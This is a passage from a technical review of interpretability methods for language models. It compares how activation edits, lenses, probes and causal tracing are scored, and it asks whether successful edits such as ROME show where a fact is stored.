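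A score called essence is more useful here. It compares the model's descriptions of the subject before and after the edit, based on the words they share. REMEDI scored 24.8, slightly below ROME's 27.0 and well below the 40.5 for stating the fact in the prompt. After an edit to make the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler work in opera, for instance, the model also wrote that he was born in Venice. The score doesn't distinguish between damage and a reasonable guess about an opera composer.

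When used as a probe, REMEDI computes one vector d for a true attribute, such as "is located in London", and another for a false one, such as "is located in Arizona". If the hidden state at "London Bridge" has a larger dot product with the false attribute's vector, the probe predicts that the model will answer incorrectly. These predictions were scored with the φ coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

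| Method | φ, errors about background facts | φ, failures to use facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true facts | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| REMEDI | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| REMEDI on a randomly initialised model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Classifier trained directly on the model's errors | 0.93 | 0.93 |

REMEDI does better than the random control, so its vectors have something in common with the model's own representations. But although the vectors edit almost perfectly, they work only modestly well as probes, probably because training optimizes a vector for its effect on the answer, not for its resemblance to what the model produces when it recalls the fact itself. ROME's search for v* has the same weakness. A high edit success rate is therefore weaker evidence about the model's own representations when it comes from a trained editor than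 when it comes from a direction the experimenter computed without using the results of any edit.

### Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders on one scale

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares a wider range of methods by treating each as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list z of interpretable features. The experimenter changes one feature, and the decoder converts the edited list back into a hidden state x̂′, which replaces x in the run.

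- For the logit lens, the features are the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the decoder is a low-rank pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix.
- The tuned lens works the same way but adds a trained correction for each layer.
- Sparse autoencoders come with their own decoder, but someone has to label their features after training.
- For a probe, the experimenter adds a multiple of its weights directly to x.

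To increase a feature in the first three methods, Bhalla and colleagues set it to a multiple α of the largest feature in z. The same α has different effects in different methods, so they measured each edit by ‖x̂′ − x‖/‖x‖, its length relative to that of the original state. This avoids the problem of unequal edit lengths in the comparison with averaged states.

The tests covered ten simple topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and used 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that mention the topic. Another language model rated the outputs' coherence, based on grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. As a check, people rated 100 outputs per model, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.71 to 0.94.

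The two lenses generally had the highest success rates for a given edit length. The exception was ReFT-r1, a set of directions trained with labelled concepts and available only for Gemma 2. When coherence stayed within one point of the unedited average, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits for reasonable success, and the model's text became less coherent.

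The probes had 100% accuracy on training and test data for every topic and model, but editing with them still worked less well than editing with the lenses. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had learned incidental features of the training sentences. They attribute the sparse autoencoders' results to inaccurate labels. A feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to represent beans, so increasing it didn't reliably produce the word "coffee".

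But this test favours the lenses, because their features are output tokens and an edit succeeds when the matching word appears in the output. Raising the score for "yoga" could push the model towards outputting "yoga" without changing how it represents the activity. The inversion test addressed a similar concern by inserting the answer's output embedding as a comparison. Here, an experimenter could distinguish a change in the concept from a push towards the word by counting related words, such as "stretching" or "mat", and excluding "yoga" itself.

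The directions of the edits also suggest that the methods work in different ways. Edits made with sparse autoencoders were almost at right angles to those made with the lenses, even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that sparse autoencoders and probes tend to capture information about earlier text, while the lenses tend to capture information about the next token. If so, two successful edits for "yoga" may change different things, and a successful edit does not by itself show which representation the model normally uses. Some edits succeed through directions the model doesn't normally use.

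The results were less consistent for religious language, gendered language and writing in French. No method did well across all the models and topics, and the logit lens could not be used for French because no small set of tokens represents the language. Asking the model to write about the topic generally worked better than any of the edits, both for these topics and for the simple ones. This matters for controlling a model's output, but it doesn't count against using the edits to test a decoded concept, because a prompt doesn't show which representation produced the answer.

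### What an edit should leave unchanged

Coherent text can still contain unintended changes. If an edit makes the model treat Paris as Berlin, the text may read well and give the intended answer about the country, even though other facts about Paris have changed too. Any score for an edit therefore needs a second part that measures specificity.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for interpretation methods, gives each method a cause score and an isolation score. Suppose a method identifies a feature as representing a city's country. The experimenter copies this feature's value from a run on Berlin into a run on Paris. The cause score is the share of such edits that change the model's answer to the new country, in this case Germany. The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes, such as language or latitude, that the model still answers as it did before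 the edit. Replacing the whole hidden state would score well on cause and badly on isolation, while an edit that does nothing would do the reverse.

The four-step test predicts that the language will change from French to German, but *RAVEL* would count that change as a failure to isolate the country.

The right prediction depends on how the model determines the language. If it derives the language from the country in later layers, even a perfectly specific edit to the country will change the language. If it stores the language separately at "Paris", the language should stay French. Questions about latitude or the city's river avoid this ambiguity, because those answers should not change in either case.

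*How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores the edited hidden state, instead of the model's answers, on completeness and selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two measures to newer editing methods. Completeness measures whether a probe for the intended concept now detects the new value. Selectivity measures whether a probe for another concept still gives the same output. The experimenters train both probes on data that the editing methods never use.

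Completeness is the probability that the concept's probe assigns to the new value. For selectivity, let p be the other probe's probabilities before the edit and q its probabilities afterwards. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …),

and selectivity is 1 − TV/m, where m is the largest distance possible from p. Their harmonic mean,

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity),

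is low if either score is low.

For example, suppose after an edit to Paris, the country probe gives Germany a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The language probe's probabilities change from 0.8 French, 0.1 German and 0.1 Spanish to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. TV is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67 and reliability is 0.77.

Khorasani and colleagues introduce HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention), which chooses edits without a probe. To change a sentence's subject from singular to plural, HDMI changes the hidden state to increase the model's score for "are" relative to "is". They compare it with three methods that use a probe to choose the edit. AlterRep moves the part of the state that a linear probe responds to, while FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of a probe's output, FGSM in one step and PGD in many small steps. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia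 sentences, where the other concept is whether a nearby noun that isn't the subject is singular or plural.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

AlterRep changes the intended concept as completely as HDMI does but disturbs the other concept more. The gap between completeness and selectivity was even wider for FGSM on one grammar task from the CausalGym benchmark, where it scored 0.98 and 0.05 respectively. Its reliability was 0.10, while an ordinary average of the two scores would have been a misleading 0.51.

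These scores don't establish that the model uses the number of the subject to choose the verb. Khorasani and colleagues made most of their edits at the last layer, where HDMI simply adds a multiple of

w_are − w_is,

the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. This raises "are" relative to "is" whatever the model has represented about the subject. By the last layer, the hidden state also contains the model's choice of verb, so a probe for number may be detecting that choice. An edit in an earlier layer, scored by both the probes and the verb the model goes on to choose, would be a better test.

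Selectivity also covers only the concept the experimenters chose to check. In the CausalGym tasks, this was the type of the most recent preposition in the prompt. All four methods scored a perfect 1 on some of these tasks, including one on gender agreement. The preposition may hardly have varied there, in which case almost any edit would have seemed selective.

### Swapping concepts of several words

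Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) address several of these problems with experiments in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They study concepts that a model needs for an answer but that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". A lens that reads only single tokens can show "black" but not "black hole".

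To find a direction for the full phrase, Gong and colleagues put it in a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. They record the hidden states over this unrelated statement, subtract its usual hidden states, and average the differences. They tested the procedure on 500 words that are normally single tokens, such as "airport", by splitting each into two tokens. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, the resulting direction was closer to the word's own Jacobian-lens direction than to that of any other word in the set.

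For the editing test, they wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different intermediate concepts, C and D. They ran the prompt for C, replaced C with D, and checked whether the model moved towards the answer for D. Testing each pair in both directions gave 2,400 trials. At several layers, the edit changes the state h to

h − (v_C · h)v_C + s v_D,

where v_C and v_D are the two directions at length one. The edit removes C from the last 12 tokens of the prompt and adds D at the last few, one for each token in D's name.

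They set the strength s to how strongly the state at the end of D's own prompt pointed along v_D in an unedited run, rather than trying different values and seeing what worked. Strength can have a large effect on the results, as it did in the Claude experiments, so if an experimenter picks it after seeing the answers, part of the success comes from that choice.

A trial counts as a clean swap if D's answer is among the model's top ten predictions and C's answer is not. The table gives the share of clean swaps in five models. The comparison method, Template Lens, uses a stored direction for each concept, computed from 200 prompts that lead up to that concept.

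| Model | Full swap | Add D only | Remove C only | Add random direction | Full swap, Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.2% | 31.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.9% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15.7% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 9.8% |

The random edits have the same strength as the real ones but don't remove C, so the fair comparison is with adding D alone. The difference is large in every model, which is good evidence that the direction for D has a specific effect. A matching control for the full swap would remove C and add a random direction.

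Losing the old answer is weak evidence because removing a concept can disrupt an answer without moving the model towards any particular alternative. When only C was removed, the old answer stayed in the top ten in 30% to 43% of trials, compared with 90% to 97% after a random edit. D's answer appeared there in only 4% to 5% of trials, about as often as after a random edit in most of the models.

The experiments also reproduce, in much newer models, the gap between reading and editing that Chanin and colleagues found. In a separate test of reading, Gong and colleagues made sure the correct concept was among the candidates and checked whether each method ranked it in the top ten at any of a range of layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, their method succeeded on 83.3% of prompts and Template Lens on 80.8%, but the two methods' clean-swap rates were 59.0% and 9.8%, respectively.

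This may be due to how Template Lens computes its directions. It subtracts the overall average state from a concept's average state, then multiplies the difference by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix. Like ordinary least squares in the earlier example, this favours directions along which states normally vary little. Because Gong and colleagues set the strength from a typical state, the edit could be very small.

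A swap can count as clean even if the model wouldn't give D's answer, because that answer only has to reach the top ten. Gong and colleagues also didn't test anything the swap should have left unchanged, so a successful swap may have altered more than the intended concept. They swapped the concepts that the prompts were designed to require, whether or not the lens had found them, and they acknowledge that a model may not represent these concepts at all. Comparing how often swaps succeed when the lens found C and when it didn't would show whether the lens's readings predict when an edit will work.

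### What each score rewards and misses

| Score | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more likely than old | Any shift from the old answer towards the new one | Damage that only lowers the old answer |
| New answer ranked first | Control over the model's prediction | Weaker effects, and changes to other answers |
| Intervention success | Getting a topic into the text | Whether the edit changed a concept or only promoted a word |
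| Coherence | Readable text that fits the prompt | Unintended changes that still read well |
| Neighbourhood score | Leaving other subjects unchanged | Other changes to the edited subject |
| Essence | Similar descriptions of the subject before and after | Whether a changed detail follows from the new fact |
| Cause and isolation | Changing one attribute without changing others | Whether other attributes ought to change as a consequence |
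| Completeness and selectivity | Changing one probe's output without changing another's | Whether the model's answer changes |
| Clean-swap rate | Bringing in the new answer and removing the old one | Whether the new answer ranks first, and effects on other questions |

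## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Researchers have also used successful edits as evidence of localization, meaning that a fact or behaviour resides in a particular part of the model. ROME's success, for example, seemed to confirm Meng and colleagues' conclusion that factual recall happens in middle-layer MLPs. But edits also succeed in layers where noise-and-restore experiments find little sign of the fact.

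### Causal tracing

Researchers call the noise-and-restore procedure causal tracing. It compares a clean run of the prompt about Paris, a run with noise added to the subject's starting vectors, and a run with the same noise but one hidden state restored to its clean value. If P is the probability of "France" in the clean, noised and restored runs, then

tracing effect = P(restored) − P(noised).

To compare facts that the model holds with different confidence, we can divide by the probability that the noise removed:

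fractional tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(noised)) / (P(clean) − P(noised)).

The fractional effect is 0 if restoring the state does nothing and 1 if it brings back the full probability. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and noise reduces this to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.462, the fractional effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

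Restoring the output of a single MLP usually has little effect, so experimenters restore a window of several neighbouring layers at once. With a window of ten, the effect reported for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the effect for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. Wide windows therefore favour layer 5 over layer 1. Hase and colleagues found that the peaks moved towards the first and last layers when they narrowed the window.

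A large tracing effect shows that the states restored at a layer carry enough information to recover the answer, but the weights at that layer may not be the best ones to change, or the only ones that could produce the answer.

### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one through the model's MLP layers, using a window of five layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited with ROME and MEMIT. Some of these peaks were at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at layer 6, the default, and at eight other layers from the first to the last.

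Their rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves,

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is now the probability of the new answer. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should have had higher rewrite scores there. Instead, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

They also fitted regressions to the scores from all layers. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a regression accounts for.

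| Predictor of the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once we know which layer was edited, the tracing effect accounts for only another 0.1% of the variation in edit success. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a link should have been easiest to find, the layer alone accounted for 92.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%. The tracing effect also added little in GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

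These figures need careful interpretation because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, and scores this close to the maximum leave little other variation for tracing to predict. The paraphrase score is a better test in this respect because the choice of layer explained just 27.9% of its variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%.

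The high scores are also a problem for localization. If a successful ROME edit at layer 6 shows that GPT-J stores the location of Paris there, then by the same reasoning an equally successful edit at layer 17 shows that the fact is stored at layer 17.

Meng and colleagues had also compared tracing with editing, but only after averaging over facts. The averages can agree even when tracing doesn't predict editing results for individual facts, as in this invented example.

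| | Layer 5 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rewrite score, both facts | 0.99 | 0.90 |

On average, tracing finds the largest effect at layer 5, and editing also works best there. For fact B, tracing finds the largest effect at layer 20, but the edit still works better at layer 5.

### Making the edit more like the tracing

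Replacing a fact differs from tracing it in several ways, so Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results would predict editing success better if the editing problem matched tracing more closely. They tried four alternative editing problems with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. One of their prompts is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The last column gives the largest increase in R² from tracing results across the four methods.

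| Editing problem | What the edit does | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard problem) | Raises the probability of a false answer, such as "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Raises the probability of whatever the model answers when the subject is noised | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Lowers the probability of "Spain" | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Raises the probability of "Spain" | 0.011 |
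| Fact Forcing | Raises the probability of "Spain" when the subject is noised | 0.032 |

Tracing added almost nothing for erasing a fact, where one might expect it to help most. It helped most with Fact Forcing, and only with fine-tuning. R² rose from 0.634 to 0.666 with five layers fine-tuned and from 0.697 to 0.724 with one. With ROME it rose by only 0.003.

Hase and colleagues attribute the Fact Forcing result to the noised input, since the other differences don't seem to matter. Problems with different target answers gave similar results, and so did raising and lowering the probability of the true answer. This makes sense because in Fact Forcing the edit has to make up for subject information that noise has destroyed, much as the restored state does in tracing, whereas an ordinary edit only has to outweigh information that is still intact. Even in Fact Forcing, the choice of layer predicted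 edit success far better than tracing did.

### Why edits work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at earlier or later layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum. If layers 5 to 10 together contribute 5 units towards "France", an edit that contributes 12 units towards "Germany" could outweigh them at layer 3 or at layer 15, provided the later layers pass it on. Holmov and colleagues measured an outsized contribution at ROME-edited layers, which is consistent with this explanation. An edit might also work through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

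The override explanation is still a hypothesis. Hase and colleagues point out that it is surprising in one respect, because later layers depend on receiving the right input, and reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

Tracing has a further problem if the layer it picks depends on wording, because a fact stored in one place shouldn't move when someone rephrases the question. Benz and colleagues traced three prompts about the Eiffel Tower to which GPT-2 XL answers "Paris", and the peaks were at layers 16, 12 and 20. Two prompts that place the Space Needle in Seattle peaked at layers 18 and 14. These are a handful of chosen cases, and tracing each prompt repeatedly with fresh noise would show how much of the spread comes from the noise.

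### Edits at random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked the same question about the behaviour of answering truthfully. They repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

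The experimenter first trains a probe on each head's output to classify whether the model has just read a truthful or an untruthful answer. The experimenter then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds to each head's output a multiple of the difference between its average output for truthful answers and its average output for untruthful ones.

This edit made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Wang and Veitch also applied the same edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. These edits did significantly worse, and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standards, this comparison with a random control is good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

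But the comparison isn't quite fair. The probes and the edits use the same head outputs, so a head with an inaccurate probe is also likely to get a poorly estimated direction. Edits to the random heads might fail only because of these poor estimates. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location.

### Finding the best edit

They treated the search as a training problem. For each question x, the training data pair a truthful answer y₊ with an untruthful one y₋. If π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π is the edited model's, then

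R = log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))

measures how far the edit has shifted the model from the untruthful answer towards the truthful one. Training minimises

(R − 1/(2τ))²,

averaged over the pairs. This objective is called IPO, and τ sets how large the shift should be. Wang and Veitch tried values from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to targets for R between 5 and 1. At R = 1, the truthful answer has become about 2.7 times as likely relative to the untruthful one, and at R = 5 about 148 times. Having a target, and not simply making R as large as possible, limits the damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

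The next step is to confine the edit to chosen heads. An attention layer adds the sum of W_h o_h over its heads to the residual stream, where o_h is the output of head h and W_h is a fixed matrix. The edit adds

(aᵀo) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads).

Here o is the list of all head outputs in the layer, b_h is the vector added at head h, and the vector a determines how strongly to apply the edit in each case. Training adjusts a and the vectors b_h and leaves the original weights unchanged.

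They first applied the edit to every head, which gave a nearly perfect combination of truthful and informative answers and served as the upper limit. Optimised edits came close to this limit at the 16 chosen heads and, in many cases, at the random heads where the simple recipe had failed.

| | Simple edit | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Difference between average outputs | Training on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers |
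| Numbers fitted to the outcome | 1, the strength | 4,224 for a single head |
| Result at the 16 chosen heads | More truthful | About as good as editing all heads |
| Result at 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as at the chosen heads |

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five heads had an accurate probe. If a successful edit to one head showed that truthfulness was located there, truthfulness would be located in at least five places.

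Each single-head edit adds its vector at one head, but as the formula is written, a uses the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer and accounts for 4,096 of the 4,224 fitted numbers. Restricting a to the same head would be a stricter test. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored on the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model writes. Wang and Veitch say these heads may be special in that narrower sense, but they don't regard the result as rigorous evidence.

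### How freedom to fit weakens the evidence

A successful edit supports a claim to the extent that success would have been unlikely if the claim were false. We can express this as a ratio,

P(success if the claim is true) / P(success if it is false).

An edit that works less often can be better evidence of where a fact is stored if it rarely works in the wrong place. Suppose we give a claim about the fact's location a 10% chance of being true. If an optimised edit succeeds 95% of the time in the right place and 90% of the time elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a success raises our estimate only to 10.5%. If an edit that the experimenter fixed in advance succeeds 80% of the time in the right place and 5% elsewhere, the ratio is 16, and a success raises the estimate to 64%.

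Fitting an edit to the outcome makes it more likely to succeed, whether or not the claim it tests is true. The edits described so far differ greatly in how much fitting they involve.

| Edit | What the experimenter fits to edit outcomes |
|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' concept swap | Not the strength, which comes from an unedited run |
| Simple edit at attention heads | The strength |
| Inverted relation map | The layer and rank, for each relation |
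| REMEDI | About 17 million numbers, fitted to other facts |
| ROME in GPT-J | The 4,096 numbers of v*, fitted to the fact being edited |
| Wang and Veitch's optimised edit | At least 4,224 numbers, fitted to other questions |

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of fitted values and on whether the test uses facts the method was fitted to. REMEDI has far more fitted values than ROME, but it is tested on facts outside its training data. ROME fits a new vector to each fact and is then tested on that same fact, so its success on the edited prompt is the weakest evidence in the table.

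### From location to use

The random-head experiment shows that a successful edit doesn't establish a unique location for a fact. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a model uses a decoded concept, because a model can use a concept in one place and also hold it in others. Suppose a probe finds a direction for countries at layer 5, and moving the model's representation of Paris along it by a preset amount changes the answer from "France" to "Germany". An optimised edit at layer 15 might have had the same effect, but that doesn't explain why the probe's direction worked.

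The experimenter should test a claim about location by applying the same procedure elsewhere in the model, and a claim about use by trying other directions of equal length at the same place. Wang and Veitch's comparison varied the heads, so it bears mainly on location. Testing random directions of equal length at the 16 chosen heads would show whether the difference between truthful and untruthful averages has a specific effect there.

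A decoder-derived edit that passes this test shows that later layers respond to the decoded direction in a specific way. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model uses this direction, since an edit can produce an internal state that would never occur in an ordinary run.

Relation maps are a less clear-cut case than probes because their decoder already contains information about the effects of edits. W is an average of the model's derivatives, so a very small edit will almost certainly move the output roughly as predicted for the cities used to compute W. A meaningful test therefore needs a new city and an edit large enough to replace the answer.

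Choosing the layer and rank by edit success reintroduces some of the fitting. Suppose the true success rate is 50% at each of 20 settings, and the experimenter tests each setting on 25 facts. The measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent measurements would average about 69%. With 1,000 facts per setting, the best would average about 53%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation would be smaller in practice. Hernandez and colleagues found that edit success and prediction match agreed less closely when they instead chose the settings that were best for decoding.

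Testing the chosen setting on new facts removes the part of the edit's apparent success that is due to luck. The edit still benefits from the search for a layer where it works, so a random control direction should get the same search. If the random direction at its best of 28 layers does nearly as well as the decoded direction at its best, the decoder has contributed little. Even so, picking one of a few hundred settings gives an experimenter far less freedom than fitting thousands of numbers to the answer.

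### Replies and later experiments

Hase and colleagues still consider tracing informative, but about a different question from editing, namely where the model carries information about a fact during a run. Tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They limit their conclusions to short factual prompts, two older models and the methods they tested.

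Later work on newer models supports the finding that the choice of layer matters more than the individual fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B with a variant of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The difference was not statistically significant in 5 of 15 comparisons, and it was small in most of the others. On CounterFact, the single layer scored 98.7% in GPT-2 XL and 100% in Gemma, while using the best layer for each fact scored 100% in both. The good layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets. Because edits at one layer succeed for nearly every fact, their success can't show where a particular fact is stored.

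The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset with long prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the best layer for each example scored 89.0%, the best fixed layer 82.6%, and the layer chosen by tracing 68.9%. Datta and colleagues reached 74.8% by choosing the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers are most aligned. They also found that layers chosen by tracing did better than randomly selected ones, so tracing has some value as a rough guide to a model as a whole.

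Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report similarly mixed results. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. In both main models tested, LLaDA and Dream, tracing and editing pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Across layers, the tracing and editing curves had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. The curves are averages over facts, so even a correlation of 0.98 is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result for individual facts.

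The strength of the tracing effect was also a poor guide to how well edits worked. Among the facts each model was most confident about, restoring the best location recovered 85.9% of the lost probability in Llama 3 8B and 31.0% in LLaDA. Yet edits to one-token answers worked about equally well in the two kinds of model. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying different ones.

Other researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B for editing, but checks the choice against editing scores for eight bands of layers. In *Moir* (2026), tracing placed the peak in Qwen3 at layer 8 before instruction tuning and at layer 14 after. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules in GPT-J and finds that formulas and descriptions peak at layers 2 to 4, while instances of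 the same rules peak at layers 13 to 15. Its method therefore edits both groups of layers.

Choosing layers by tracing can improve results only slightly on ordinary measures. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. The basic success score was 95.2% with tracing and 94.8% without. The difference was larger on a finer-grained test of whether edits generalise, where the scores were 75.0% with tracing and 70.9% without.

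The strongest case for localization also depends on harder tests. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing methods based only on the model's output are poor guides to editing, because fine-tuning the components these methods select often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They propose looking for the layers that add a fact to the subject's state. For a dataset linking 1,567 athletes to their sports, they trained probes and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, they identified the components that turn the stored information into an answer, then looked for the MLPs that affect the answer through those components.

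They fine-tuned these MLPs in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in components chosen by tracing or at random. Edits to the fact-adding MLPs carried over better to multiple-choice versions of the question. These edits also resisted relearning, a test in which the experimenters retrain the model on half of the original facts and check whether the other half return. Probes also found more of the new answer inside the model, though this evidence is less independent for the sports facts because probes had helped choose the layers.

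Comparing edits in different places under equal conditions, with tests the edits were not trained to pass, gives better evidence about where a fact is stored than a successful rewrite does. For example, an experimenter could make equally large edits in several groups of layers, each of which makes the model answer "Germany" to the original prompt about Paris. The experimenter could then test which edits still produce "Germany" in a multiple-choice question, and which still lead the model to place Paris in Germany after it has relearned that Lyon is in France.

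## How an activation edit can wrongly confirm or wrongly reject a concept

An experimenter can wrongly confirm a decoded concept when editing it changes the answer as predicted, but through a route that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. The experimenter can also wrongly reject a concept that the model does use, if other copies of the information or other components compensate for the edit and leave the answer unchanged.

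### A patch through an idle direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the best-known kind of false confirmation, which can be illustrated with two numbers. Suppose a layer's state is A = (1, 0) for a German city and B = (−1, 0) for a French one. The layer outputs only the second number, and later layers treat a positive output as evidence for Germany. The output is 0 for both cities, so the model's information about the country must come from somewhere else.

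A patch from A into B along a direction v of length one gives B the position that A has along v, and leaves everything else in B as it was:

B′ = B + (vᵀA − vᵀB)v.

Take v = (1, 1)/√2. Then vᵀA = 1/√2 and vᵀB = −1/√2, so the difference is √2 and

B′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The output, which was 0 in both original runs, rises to 1 and moves the model's prediction towards "Germany".

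| Patch from A into B | Resulting state | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

The direction combines two numbers, and patching either one alone doesn't change the output. The first number varies with the country but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second can affect the output but doesn't normally vary, so they call its direction dormant. Patching along the combined direction uses the variation in the first number to change the second, which then changes the output. Here, patching this one direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole state, which should make an experimenter suspicious.

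More generally, let v make an angle θ with the disconnected direction, and let d be the distance between A and B along that direction. The patch then moves the state along the dormant direction by

d × cos θ × sin θ,

which is largest at 45°, where it equals d/2. A search for the most effective patch will therefore favour an equal mixture of the two.

MLP layers can easily contain such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find an illusory direction in most MLPs between a component that writes a concept to the residual stream and a component that reads it. The hidden activations of these MLPs will vary with the concept, because each MLP takes its input from the residual stream. The second matrix can also write in any direction,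 because it has full rank.

### Experiments on names and facts

They first tested this on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to" with "Mary". According to an earlier analysis of GPT-2 small, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. That analysis found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

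Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name order in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after the layer. They then patched along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The first score below is the percentage by which patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed. For the MLP, the effective part of a direction is the part that the second matrix doesn't map to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that can affect the three main name-copying heads.

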